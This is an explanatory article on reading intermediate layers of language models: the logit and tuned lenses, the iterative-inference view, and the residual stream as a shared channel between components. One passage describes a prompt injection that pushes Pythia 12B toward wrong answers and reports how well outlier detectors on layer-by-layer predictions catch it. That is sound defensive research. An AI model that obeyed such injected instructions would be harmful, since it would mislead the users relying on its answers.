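# Iterative inference and the reading of intermediate layers in language models

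## How layers pass information on, and how a middle layer is decoded

Iterative inference is the hypothesis that each layer of a deep neural network slightly improves a single running estimate. In a language model, the estimate would be a guess at the next word of a text. Since 2020, researchers have looked for such guesses by converting a model's internal numbers at a layer partway up into words and checking whether a rough version of the final answer is already there. Many of the resulting words are plausible early guesses, but others are harder to explain this way. For example, a model completing a sentence about an animal that spins webs may yield "spider" at an intermediate layer, although the word is not in the prompt and would make no sense as the next word.

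People who work on these methods disagree about what the decoded words are. The disagreement depends on how a language model passes information from layer to layer and on the arithmetic that turns a layer's numbers into words.

### Tokens and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer reads text as *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early decoding work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Less common words often take several tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), their paper on a browser tool for looking inside models.

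The model first looks up a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each token. GPT-2 then adds a second vector that marks the token's place in the text, because a transformer has no built-in way to represent word order, as *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) explains. The sum is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. GPT-2 ranges from 12 layers and a stream 768 numbers wide in the smallest model to 48 layers and 1,600 numbers in the largest. The value of the stream at one layer and position, on a particular input, is called an *activation*.

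A layer has two components, an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Write $h_{\ell-1}$ for the residual stream before layer $\ell$ and $h_\ell$ for the stream after it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, give the update as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

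So the state after the layer is the state before it plus two outputs, and the MLP works on a state that already includes what attention has just added. Applying the rule all the way down to the starting vector $h_0$ gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big).$$

The stream at any layer is a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that the stream does no processing of its own. A component reads from it by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding a vector. What a layer writes stays in the total unless a later layer adds its negative.

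Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Each attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel. At a given position, a head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector from each position up to and including that one. It converts these dot products into weights that add up to one, uses the weights to average a third set of vectors (the values), multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. By the middle of the network, the activation at the last word of a question may therefore contain information from any earlier word.

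The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix that usually maps it into a much larger space, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. Barez and colleagues associate MLPs with transforming features and retrieving facts, and attention with routing, but they describe these as tendencies, using the words "often" and "primarily".

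The equations leave out *normalisation*, which rescales a vector to a standard size to keep its numbers in a workable range. The original transformer normalised the stream itself after each addition. GPT-2 normalises only the copy that each component reads, so the stream remains a plain sum. Both Elhage and colleagues and Barez and colleagues drop the step from their notation, reasoning that for any one input it is close to a fixed linear adjustment, which neighbouring matrices can absorb, together with multiplication by a single number. That number changes from input to input, so leaving out normalisation is a simplification that does have effects.

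### From the last layer to a prediction

After the final layer $L$, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix* $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of scores, one per token, known as *logits*. The logit $z_v$ of token $v$ is the dot product of the normalised state with that token's row, so it is high when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities:

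$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L), \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Every token receives a positive probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Only the differences between logits affect these probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

The model performs this calculation at every position in the prompt because it is trained to predict the next token at each one. A chat user sees only the predictions for tokens after the prompt. To write a longer reply, the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again.

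### The logit lens

A vector from a middle layer has the same width as one from the last layer, so nothing prevents a researcher from multiplying it by $W_U$ too. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist did so with GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post that named the method the *logit lens*. With the final normalisation included, the formula is

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

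A *lens* is any method that turns a middle-layer activation into scores over the vocabulary, and a *readout* is the ranked list of tokens it returns at one layer and position. The tuned lens of 2023 and the Jacobian lens of 2026 apply a map, estimated separately for each layer, to the activation before the two steps above. The logit lens is popular largely because it needs no such fitting.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) explains the formula by treating the final state as $h_\ell$ plus everything the remaining layers add. The logit lens sets these additions to zero, so its readout is exactly what the model would output if every layer after $\ell$ contributed nothing, although the real model never runs that way.

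The decoded result is easy to understand at the first and last layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the stream at the first layer as encoding little more than the current token. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up tokens and to score them, so decoding its starting vector more or less returns the input token. At the last layer, the stream holds the prediction by construction. The architecture doesn't guarantee that the layers in between can be decoded this way. As nostalgebraist observed, a network could carry out the same computation with its middle layers in quite different coordinates, and the lens would then return gibberish.

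*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open Google model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers that the article shows, starting at layer 15, the readouts contain continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". After layer 26, "spider" and "legs" appear among the top eight tokens, and "eight" joins them at layer 29. Unlike "been" and "eight", "spider" would not continue the sentence grammatically. It is an *intermediate concept*, something the model must work out to reach the answer but that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

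Two measures recur in work of this kind. The *rank* of a token is its place in the readout, so a researcher can follow the eventual answer as it climbs from, say, 3,000th to first. Rank ignores how the probability is spread over the list. The *KL divergence* takes in the whole distribution. For a final distribution $p$ and a middle-layer distribution $q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

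The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are equal, and it becomes large when $q$ gives very little probability to tokens that $p$ favours. It is not a true distance, because swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value. Treating it as one led to a misreading in nostalgebraist's original post, which showed the KL divergence of each layer from the output and described the prediction as jumping away from the input and then converging smoothly. After a reader commented, nostalgebraist added a correction saying that KL divergence does not measure progress along a path, and that the jump looked far smaller when the layers were compared with the input.

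### An example by hand

A toy model shows the ambiguity in a readout. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in the unembedding matrix are "France" (1, 0), "Paris" (0, 1) and "the" (−1, −1). The model has no normalisation. The prompt asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne, and the state at the last position after layer 1 is (2, 0).

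The dot products of (2, 0) with the three rows are 2, 0 and −2. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.14, and dividing each by their sum, 8.52, gives the probabilities. Layer 2 then adds (−1, 3), the sum of its attention and MLP outputs. The state becomes (1, 3), and the same steps give the model's actual output.

| State | Logits: France, Paris, the | Probabilities: France, Paris, the |
|---|---|---|
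| After layer 1: (2, 0) | 2, 0, −2 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| After layer 2: (1, 3) | 1, 3, −4 | 0.12, 0.88, 0.00 |

"Paris" moves from rank 2 to rank 1. The KL divergence of the layer-1 readout from the final output is 1.53 with natural logarithms, or about 2.2 bits. The reverse order also gives 1.53, by coincidence. Each logit is the sum of the two layers' contributions. The final score of 3 for "Paris" comes entirely from layer 2, while layer 1 adds 2 to the score for "France" and layer 2 subtracts 1, leaving 1. Normalisation would change some of these results. If it halved the layer-1 state to (1, 0), the tokens would stay in the same order, but the probability of "France" would drop from 0.87 to 0.67. Such rescaling changes probabilities but not ranks, which is a reason to be wary of comparing raw probabilities across layers.

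All the arithmetic is now on the table, and it still does not settle what "France" was at layer 1.

"France" may have been a poor draft of the answer, on the right subject but with the wrong word, that layer 2 corrected. This fits the *refinement view*, in which middle layers hold a draft of the next-token prediction and later layers improve it. "France" may instead have been a fact that layer 1 stored so that layer 2 could look up the capital, and never a candidate for the next token. This fits the *shared-channel view*, in which the residual stream carries messages between components, and many of these messages are not predictions. Or "France" may appear only because layer 1 was decoded with the last layer's matrix. Its row in that matrix is the closest to (2, 0), but (2, 0) could stand for something else in the coordinates that layer 2 reads. On the *sceptical view*, a readout is evidence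 about the lens until separate tests show that it reflects the model's computation.

The −1 that layer 2 adds in the "France" direction fits three readings about equally well. It could demote a wrong guess, clear away a message that is no longer needed, or have no meaning in terms of countries. A single vector could also be both a draft and a message.

### Reading a state and changing it

A lens by itself supplies only correlational evidence, such as "France" appearing in the readout when the prompt is about France. Causal evidence requires changing an activation, running the rest of the model, and checking whether the output changes.

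The simplest intervention is *ablation*, the removal of a component or of one direction from the computation. To remove a direction $w$ from an activation $h$, subtract the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

With $w$ = (1, 0), the "France" direction, the toy state (2, 0) becomes (0, 0). The next step depends on how layer 2 computes its update, which no readout shows. If layer 2 computes the capital from the "France" coordinate, its update will change and "Paris" may well lose its lead. If it instead uses the word "champagne", by attending to an earlier position, it will still add (−1, 3). The final state is then (−1, 3), and "Paris" has a probability of 0.98, higher than before.

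Barez and colleagues warn that ablation can mislead in two ways. The model may use the removed information even if its output doesn't change, because a second copy elsewhere may take over. And if the output does change, the removal may have damaged something besides the target. Researchers therefore also use the *swap*, which replaces one concept's direction in an activation with another's, and *activation patching*, which copies an entire activation from one run of the model into another.

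Lincroft and colleagues report a patching experiment similar to the toy example. They ran Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and applied the logit lens at layer 20 to the token "Tower". "France" ranked first in the readout and "Paris" third. They then ran the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and, at layer 20, replaced the activation at the last token of "Colosseum" with the one from "Tower". This changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

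That activation therefore carried enough information to redirect the answer, at least for this pair of prompts. This does not establish that the information was "France", because the patch moved the whole vector, including whatever had put "Paris" in third place and anything the lens did not display.

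## The view that each layer improves a running prediction

The refinement view comes from image recognition. In 2015 the residual network, or ResNet, made it practical to train image classifiers with dozens or hundreds of layers. A ResNet is made of blocks of a few layers each, and every block adds its output to its input instead of replacing that input. The transformer's residual stream follows the same design.

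Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) argued in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* that the prevailing view of deep networks fitted ResNets badly. Most researchers at the time thought that each layer computed a new set of more abstract features, starting with edges, then shapes, then objects. If each layer built its features from the previous layer's, deleting one should ruin the features in every layer above it, but other researchers had already deleted layers from trained ResNets with little harm.

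Their alternative was *unrolled iterative estimation*. A ResNet has a few stages, each a run of blocks of the same width. The first block of a stage gives a rough estimate of a set of features, and the later blocks correct that estimate without switching to different features. Write $a_i^k$ for the value of feature $i$ after block $k$, and $A_i$ for the value it is converging to. Greff and colleagues required the estimate to be right on average over images:

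$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0.$$

Subtracting the same condition for block $k-1$ gives $\mathbb{E}[F_i] = 0$, where $F_i$ is what block $k$ adds to the feature. A block may raise a feature on one image and lower it on another, but its additions must average to zero over the whole collection.

They checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ResNet. In the first three of the network's four stages, the average error stayed close to zero and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, the early estimates were too low. The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sum of independent random steps also gets closer to its final value as fewer steps remain.

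### Why training might favour small improvements

Greff and colleagues wrote about features, which can stabilize without any prediction improving. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) made the connection to predictions in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*.

Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss that would result from applying the network's final classifier directly to the state $h$. In a language model this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the logit lens gives to the correct next token. A block changes $h$ to $h + F(h)$. If the change is small, calculus gives

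$$\mathcal{L}(h + F(h)) \approx \mathcal{L}(h) + F(h)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(h).$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}(h)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the dot product is negative when the block moves $h$ downhill. Applying the same step to every block from $i$ to the end gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(h_j).$$

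Training lowers the left-hand side. It can do this by making the terms of the sum negative, in which case each block takes something like a step of gradient descent. The step would adjust an activation while the network runs, whereas gradient descent normally adjusts a network's weights during training.

The toy model with "France" and "Paris" is small enough to check. After layer 1 the state is (2, 0), and the loss on the correct answer, "Paris", is 2.14. The gradient there is (0.85, −0.90). Layer 2 adds (−1, 3), whose dot product with the gradient is −3.55, so the loss should fall. It falls to 0.13, but the formula predicted a fall of 3.55, which is more than the entire loss. The argument needs small steps, for which the formula is more accurate. For a step a tenth of the size, (−0.1, 0.3), the predicted fall is 0.355 and the true one is 0.345.

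The derivation also has a gap that remains even when the steps are small. Training acts on the loss at the end of the network, so it constrains the sum but not the individual terms. The toy model starts from (0, 0), where all three tokens are equally likely and the loss is 1.10. Layer 1 raises the loss to 2.14, then layer 2 lowers it to 0.13, and training acts only on that final value. The derivation therefore gives a reason to expect each block to lower the loss, but whether real blocks do so is an empirical question.

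Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four ResNet designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured the cosine between each block's output and the gradient of the loss. A cosine of −1 would mean that the block moved the representation in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and 0 would mean that it moved at right angles to that direction. The cosine was negative for every block, and more strongly negative for later blocks.

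In the two designs with no extra convolution layers between stages, the first block added a vector up to twice as long as its input, while the later blocks added far less. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early blocks build new representations and late blocks refine them. Where a design had extra layers between stages, those layers built most of the new representations and the blocks mostly refined them. These 2017 results were evidence against the strict form of the hypothesis, in which every layer refines.

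A truly iterative procedure applies the same function repeatedly. Running the last block of a trained 110-layer ResNet for 20 extra steps, as such a procedure would, at first made the activations explode. With the block's output rescaled, accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, a gain of roughly five images out of about 51, although the loss on the whole test set got worse. Training a network whose later blocks shared one set of weights also went badly until each repetition had its own normalisation settings. With those separate settings, a 110-layer network with shared blocks misclassified 6.62% of test images. An ordinary 38-layer network of about the same size misclassified 6.99%, and an ordinary 110-layer network with three times the parameters misclassified 6.13%.

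Belrose and colleagues repeated the cosine measurement in 2023 on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers. On about 16 million tokens of text, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer. This downhill tilt was small, with a cosine never larger than 0.05 in magnitude, but chance would produce a far smaller one. Each vector covers every position in a text and so has over eight million dimensions, and only 5% of random pairs of such vectors have a cosine below −0.0006.

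The gradient argument leaves nearly all of a layer's update unexplained. With a cosine of 0.05, only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient, since that share is the square of the cosine. Some of the misalignment is unavoidable because the gradient depends on the token that actually came next, which the model has no access to.

### Sensible guesses in the middle of GPT-2

The first evidence in language models came from charts in *interpreting GPT*, for which nostalgebraist decoded every other layer of the 48-layer GPT-2 as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The middle layers' predictions were often wrong but close. After "model with 175", they predicted "million" where the text has "billion". After "an aut", an early layer completed the word as "autoreceptor", and a later layer changed it to "autoregressive". By the middle of the network, GPT-2's final choice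 of token usually ranked high, even where it wasn't yet first.

The predictions were typically nonsense in the earliest layers, then words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, though some of these phases were sometimes missing. A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an earlier Google language model, had described essentially the same technique a few months before.

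Two features of GPT-2 could explain why the readouts make sense. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the coordinates stay the same unless a layer learns to change them. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favours changing the input a little at every layer over changing it a lot at one. For example, spreading a weight of 1 over ten layers at 0.1 each lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.1.

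The input token seemed to vanish after the first layer, whereas on that reasoning the layers should have changed gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output. From this, nostalgebraist speculated that GPT-2 mostly "thinks in predictive space", turning the input into a guess at once and then refining the guess. The later comparison with the input suggested a less abrupt change, since many input tokens still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, out of 50,257, well up the network.

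GPT-2 retained the word "plasma" unusually well, but this is also the hardest example to reconcile with the refinement view. The first sentence of the text said that people who say "plasma" sometimes mean a state of matter, and the second began "Other times, when people say plasma". At the second "say", GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked far down until the very last layers. The model must have kept the information in a form that the lens did not display as a guess. From the start, nostalgebraist had described the lens as showing only some of what happens inside the model.

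The logit lens worked less well on some other models. A note of May 2021 reported tests on models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo and CTRL, some of which needed a modified decoder. According to Belrose and colleagues, the plain lens produced nothing useful on GPT-Neo, and the modification, which kept the model's last layer as part of the lens, helped only partly. A possible reason, raised in the discussion of *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, an online post about that model's internals, is that most of each token embedding is a constant that all tokens share. The embeddings have an average length of 11.4, and their mean has length 11. With BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, Belrose and colleagues found that the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token, whereas GPT-2 had seemed to discard the input token.

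### How MLP layers raise the score of a word

A chart of readouts displays a draft changing without showing what changes it. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked for the cause in the MLPs. The output of an MLP is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i m_i v_i,$$

where the $v_i$ come from its second matrix and the coefficients $m_i$ depend on the input. The smallest GPT-2 has about 36,000 such vectors. Let $e_w$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for token $w$. Leaving normalisation aside, adding $m_i v_i$ to the stream raises the logit of $w$ by $m_i\, e_w\cdot v_i$, which multiplies the token's weight in the softmax by the exponential of that number. Every vector therefore has its own fixed ranking of the vocabulary, from the tokens it promotes most to those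 it pushes down hardest.

Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of sampled vectors. One GPT-2 vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". In GPT-2 the students could assign 37% of the top tokens to some concept, against 16% for random vectors with matching statistics. In WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, the figures were 55% and 23%. But when the students examined the output of a whole MLP in GPT-2, which is a sum of such vectors, the share was about 12% after excluding stopwords and punctuation. The sum is mostly unreadable even though the individual vectors are readable, which is not quite what one would expect if the layer as a whole were improving a prediction.

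The team then ran 2,000 Wikipedia sentences through a 24-layer GPT-2 and recorded how the ten largest vectors in a layer's sum changed the leading token's score. When an MLP moved the eventual answer into first place for good, the strongest of the ten raised that token's score by 8.5 on average, and the mean over all ten was 1.3. When a leading token lost first place, the mean was only 0.1. Tokens seem to lose first place because other tokens' scores rise, and seldom because a layer lowers their own. The last two layers, however, made large negative contributions to the leading token's score.

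If the late layers only refine an answer that is already settled, a program should be able to stop early. Geva and colleagues wrote a rule that uses which vectors are active to predict when WikiLM's top word will no longer change. Stopping there gave the full model's answer 94% of the time and saved 20% of the computation. They also strengthened ten vectors in GPT-2 that promote words such as "safe" and "thank". On prompts chosen to provoke toxic continuations, this cut the rate of such continuations from 58.5% to 30.8%, with some loss of fluency.

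This evidence supports the refinement view's claim that an MLP's additions move particular words up the ranking. It gives less support to the idea that the ranking is a list of candidates for the next token. A vector for drinks represents a category, and Geva and colleagues describe the vectors as encoding general concepts more than specific tokens.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens leaves out what the remaining layers add. If those additions are far from zero on average, its readout is biased towards some tokens on every input. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias as the KL divergence between the average final distribution and the average readout. It was 4 or 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the same measure was 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they used.

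A bias of that size matters especially to the refinement view. If a forecaster's estimates always drift in the same direction, anyone who notices can win by betting against them. Readouts that drift predictably therefore can't be tracking a reasonable belief as it changes with new evidence.

The *tuned lens* corrects the activation before decoding it:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

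The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average of what the skipped later layers would have added, which would be zero under Greff and colleagues' condition. The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those the unembedding matrix uses.

1. Freeze the model. For each layer, set $A_\ell$ to the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ to zero, so that the starting point is the logit lens.
2. Run a batch of text through the model, keeping the activation $h_\ell$ at every layer and the final distribution $p$ at every position.
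3. Compute the readout $q_\ell$ from $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, and average $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)$ over positions.
4. Change $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ by one step of gradient descent to reduce that average, leave the unembedding matrix alone, and go back to step 2 with new text.

Belrose and colleagues trained the maps on text held out from the model's own pretraining where they could get it, and otherwise on text from the Pile, a large open collection. They trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in all. Training a full set of maps took under an hour on one machine with eight A40 graphics processors. For a stream 768 numbers wide, each map's matrix has about 590,000 entries, compared with nearly 39 million per matrix if every layer had its own unembedding. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) still uses this recipe, training its lenses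 for LLaMA models on the Pile for 250 steps.

Step 3 trains the lens to match the model's own output rather than the actual next token. This keeps the lens from picking up facts about the text that the model hasn't learned. But it also trains the lens at every layer to resemble the final output, so some of the agreement between middle and final layers comes from that training.

### Results on transformers and recurrent models

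*Perplexity* is a common measure of how well a distribution predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 means the same uncertainty as choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Belrose and colleagues compared the two lenses on the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia families and on GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest at 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens had lower perplexity throughout. Its perplexity fell with each layer, and the sequence of readouts, which they call the *prediction trajectory*, tended to converge smoothly on the model's output. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens returned nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens gave plausible words much earlier.

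This is the best quantitative evidence for the refinement view, though it dates from 2023 and comes from models far smaller than those now in use. Belrose and colleagues also ran causal tests and found that directions with a strong effect on the lens's predictions tended to affect the model's output too. Later researchers have questioned whether a tuned lens shows the model's intermediate steps or predicts the final output directly.

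Prediction trajectories have practical uses regardless of what they represent. A prompt injection is text instructing a model to ignore its instructions and do something else. Belrose and colleagues added an injection that called for a particular wrong answer to multiple-choice questions for Pythia 12B. They recorded the log-probability of each option at each layer and fitted standard outlier detectors to these trajectories for normal prompts only. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random injected prompt as more anomalous than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

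| Task | Tuned lens, better of two detectors | Logit lens, better of two detectors | Middle-layer activations, no lens | Pythia's accuracy before and after the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 67.1%, 0.0% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 82.9%, 49.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5%, 24.7% |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 95.5%, 62.6% |

Detecting attacked prompts from their prediction trajectories worked perfectly or nearly perfectly on five of the nine tasks. But a simpler method, which measures how unusual the activation at one middle layer is without decoding it into words, did as well or better on every task except ARC-Challenge.

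If the model improves a guess layer by layer, it should settle on answers to easy questions in earlier layers. Belrose and colleagues define the *prediction depth* of a prompt as the number of layers after which the top answer stops changing. They compared it with how late in training Pythia 12B settled on its answer to the same prompt. The two were positively correlated on all 11 tasks they report, from 0.16 on RTE to 0.66 on PiQA, so prompts the model took longer to learn also tended to need more layers.

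Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, extended the test to recurrent networks by training tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and a 3-billion-parameter RWKV model. These networks carry a fixed-size memory from token to token instead of using attention to look back at every earlier position, but they still stack layers that add to a residual stream. Perplexity again fell at every layer and stayed below that of the logit lens. This suggests that attention does not produce the pattern. The residual connections are the obvious candidate, as the gradient argument would suggest.

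The earliest layers of Mamba decoded to the input tokens. Paulo and colleagues attributed this to Mamba using one matrix both to look up tokens and to score them. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 also uses one matrix for both, and its early layers rarely decoded to the input tokens.

### What could count against the view

Adding each layer's output to the residual stream guarantees only that the outputs accumulate, not that they improve the prediction. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) states that this addition ensures that information is preserved and gradually refined, but a layer can add the negative of what an earlier layer wrote, or something irrelevant to the next token. The refinement view is useful because it is a claim about what layers do beyond accumulating outputs, and it could turn out to be false.

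If each layer improves a running prediction, readouts from successive layers should approach the model's output. They do under the tuned lens, but the lens was trained to match that output. Training can't fully explain the result, because the lens is limited to an affine map and would fail at a layer where the model had not yet worked out the answer, or held it in a form that such a map couldn't extract. A steady fall in perplexity therefore means that more and more of the answer becomes easy to extract. It is harder to tell from this curve whether the model holds a provisional prediction at the earlier layers, since the curve would look much the same if those layers were gathering information from which a good affine map could already make a rough guess.

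The view also implies steady progress towards the model's final output, which may not be the correct answer. When Belrose and colleagues gave several models worked examples with wrong labels before a test question, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to the level of guessing by the last one. The late layers moved the prediction closer to the model's output but further from the correct answer. Other researchers had already found this effect with the logit lens.

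*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a cleaner case of later layers making predictions worse. The models, including Google's Gemma 4 E4B, read sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose correct next-token probabilities can be calculated exactly. Tuned-lens readouts at early-to-middle layers were closer to those probabilities than the models' final output was. A defender of refinement can consistently answer that each layer brings the estimate closer to the final output, whether or not that output is correct. But this gives up much of the idea's appeal, because it no longer implies that each layer makes the prediction more accurate.

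Finally, if neighbouring layers make similar small corrections to one estimate, they should be roughly interchangeable, and repeating some of them should be harmless and might help. Several lines of work start from this idea. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tables of data, treats the finding that later layers correct or soften the errors of earlier ones as evidence for iterative inference. It gives the "looped" transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly and can perform better without extra parameters, as a practical use of the idea. However, a looped transformer learns to reuse its layers during training, so its success doesn't show what the layers of an ordinary model do.

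*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) tests this view on ordinary models by passing the stream through a chosen range of layers several times, without retraining. The method blends old and new states to keep the process stable. Jastrzębski and colleagues had a similar problem in 2017, when the values in their repeated block grew out of control without rescaling. If a layer reliably improved any state it received, repeating it should not require such corrections. A trained layer seems to work on the kind of state it normally receives from the layer below, and its own output is already slightly different.

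## The view that the residual stream is a shared channel between components

The refinement view treats the residual stream as an estimate of the next token, whereas Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. Within a position, attention heads and MLPs can get information from earlier components only through the stream. On this account, an activation at a middle layer holds many messages at once. Some raise the score of the next token, while others are used only by a component several layers up or at a later position.

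### Virtual weights

Because components read and write by linear maps, a single matrix describes the direct connection between any two of them. Suppose an earlier component has computed an internal vector $a_1$, such as the values of an MLP's neurons. It writes $W_O^1 a_1$ to the stream, where $W_O^1$ is its output matrix. Call everything else in the stream $r$. A later component at the same position starts by multiplying the stream by its own input matrix $W_I^2$:

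$$W_I^2\,(W_O^1 a_1 + r) = (W_I^2 W_O^1)\,a_1 + W_I^2\, r.$$

Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_I^2 W_O^1$ a *virtual weight*. It works like the ordinary weights between neighbouring layers, even when twenty layers separate the two components. If the product is zero, the later component receives nothing directly from the earlier one.

A two-dimensional residual stream can carry two messages at once. Writer A adds multiples of (1, 1) and writer B adds multiples of (1, −1). In later layers, reader A takes the dot product of the stream with (0.5, 0.5), and reader B takes it with (0.5, −0.5). The virtual weight from writer A to reader A is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the one from writer B to reader A is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If A writes 3 and B writes 2, the stream is (3, 3) + (2, −2) = (5, 1). Reader A recovers 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 and reader B recovers 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, although neither number is an entry in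 the stream.

A lens applied to this stream decodes the sum of the two messages. With the unembedding rows of the earlier toy model, the sum (5, 1) gives "France" a probability of 0.98, whatever each message represented.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, and directions get their meaning from the components that use them. Rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

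### Limited bandwidth

Two dimensions have room for only two separate messages. Suppose a writer C adds 4 × (1, 0), which makes the stream (9, 1). Reader A then gets 5 instead of 3, and reader B gets 4 instead of 2.

The residual stream in real models is far more crowded than this. In the smallest GPT-2, each attention head writes to at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. Twelve heads could therefore use separate subspaces, but the model has 144. MLP neurons also write to the stream, and Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1, and so do the neurons in the later layers.

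Most messages must therefore overlap. This does little harm if the messages that share directions are rarely active together. But overlap creates virtual weights between components that never work together on real text, so a large virtual weight doesn't prove that the model uses the connection.

If space in the residual stream is scarce, clearing it should be useful. In the two-writer example, a component could read with (0.5, −0.5) and write back the negative of what it finds. From (5, 1) it reads 2 and adds (−2, 2), leaving (3, 3), which removes B's message without changing A's. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this "memory management" in the weights of trained models. Some MLP neurons had output weights pointing almost opposite to their input weights, and some attention heads that mostly attended to their own position had weights that would reverse much of what they read. Because this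 evidence came only from weights, Elhage and colleagues cautioned that such components might delete information only in certain cases. Across whole layers, the same behaviour could look like the correction of a wrong guess.

Their analysis of larger models also found that the embedding and unembedding vectors lay mostly in a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions. This leaves the remaining dimensions free for other information, which would hardly affect a logit-lens readout because the unembedding vectors barely overlap with it.

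### A message between two attention heads

The paper's best-understood example of one component passing information to another comes from a model with two layers of attention and no MLPs. One head in the first layer attends mainly to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the stream at the current position. In a text containing "Harry Potter", the stream at "Potter" then records that the previous token was "Harry". When "Harry" appears again later, a head in the second layer matches it with this record, attends to "Potter", and raises the score of "Potter" as the next token.

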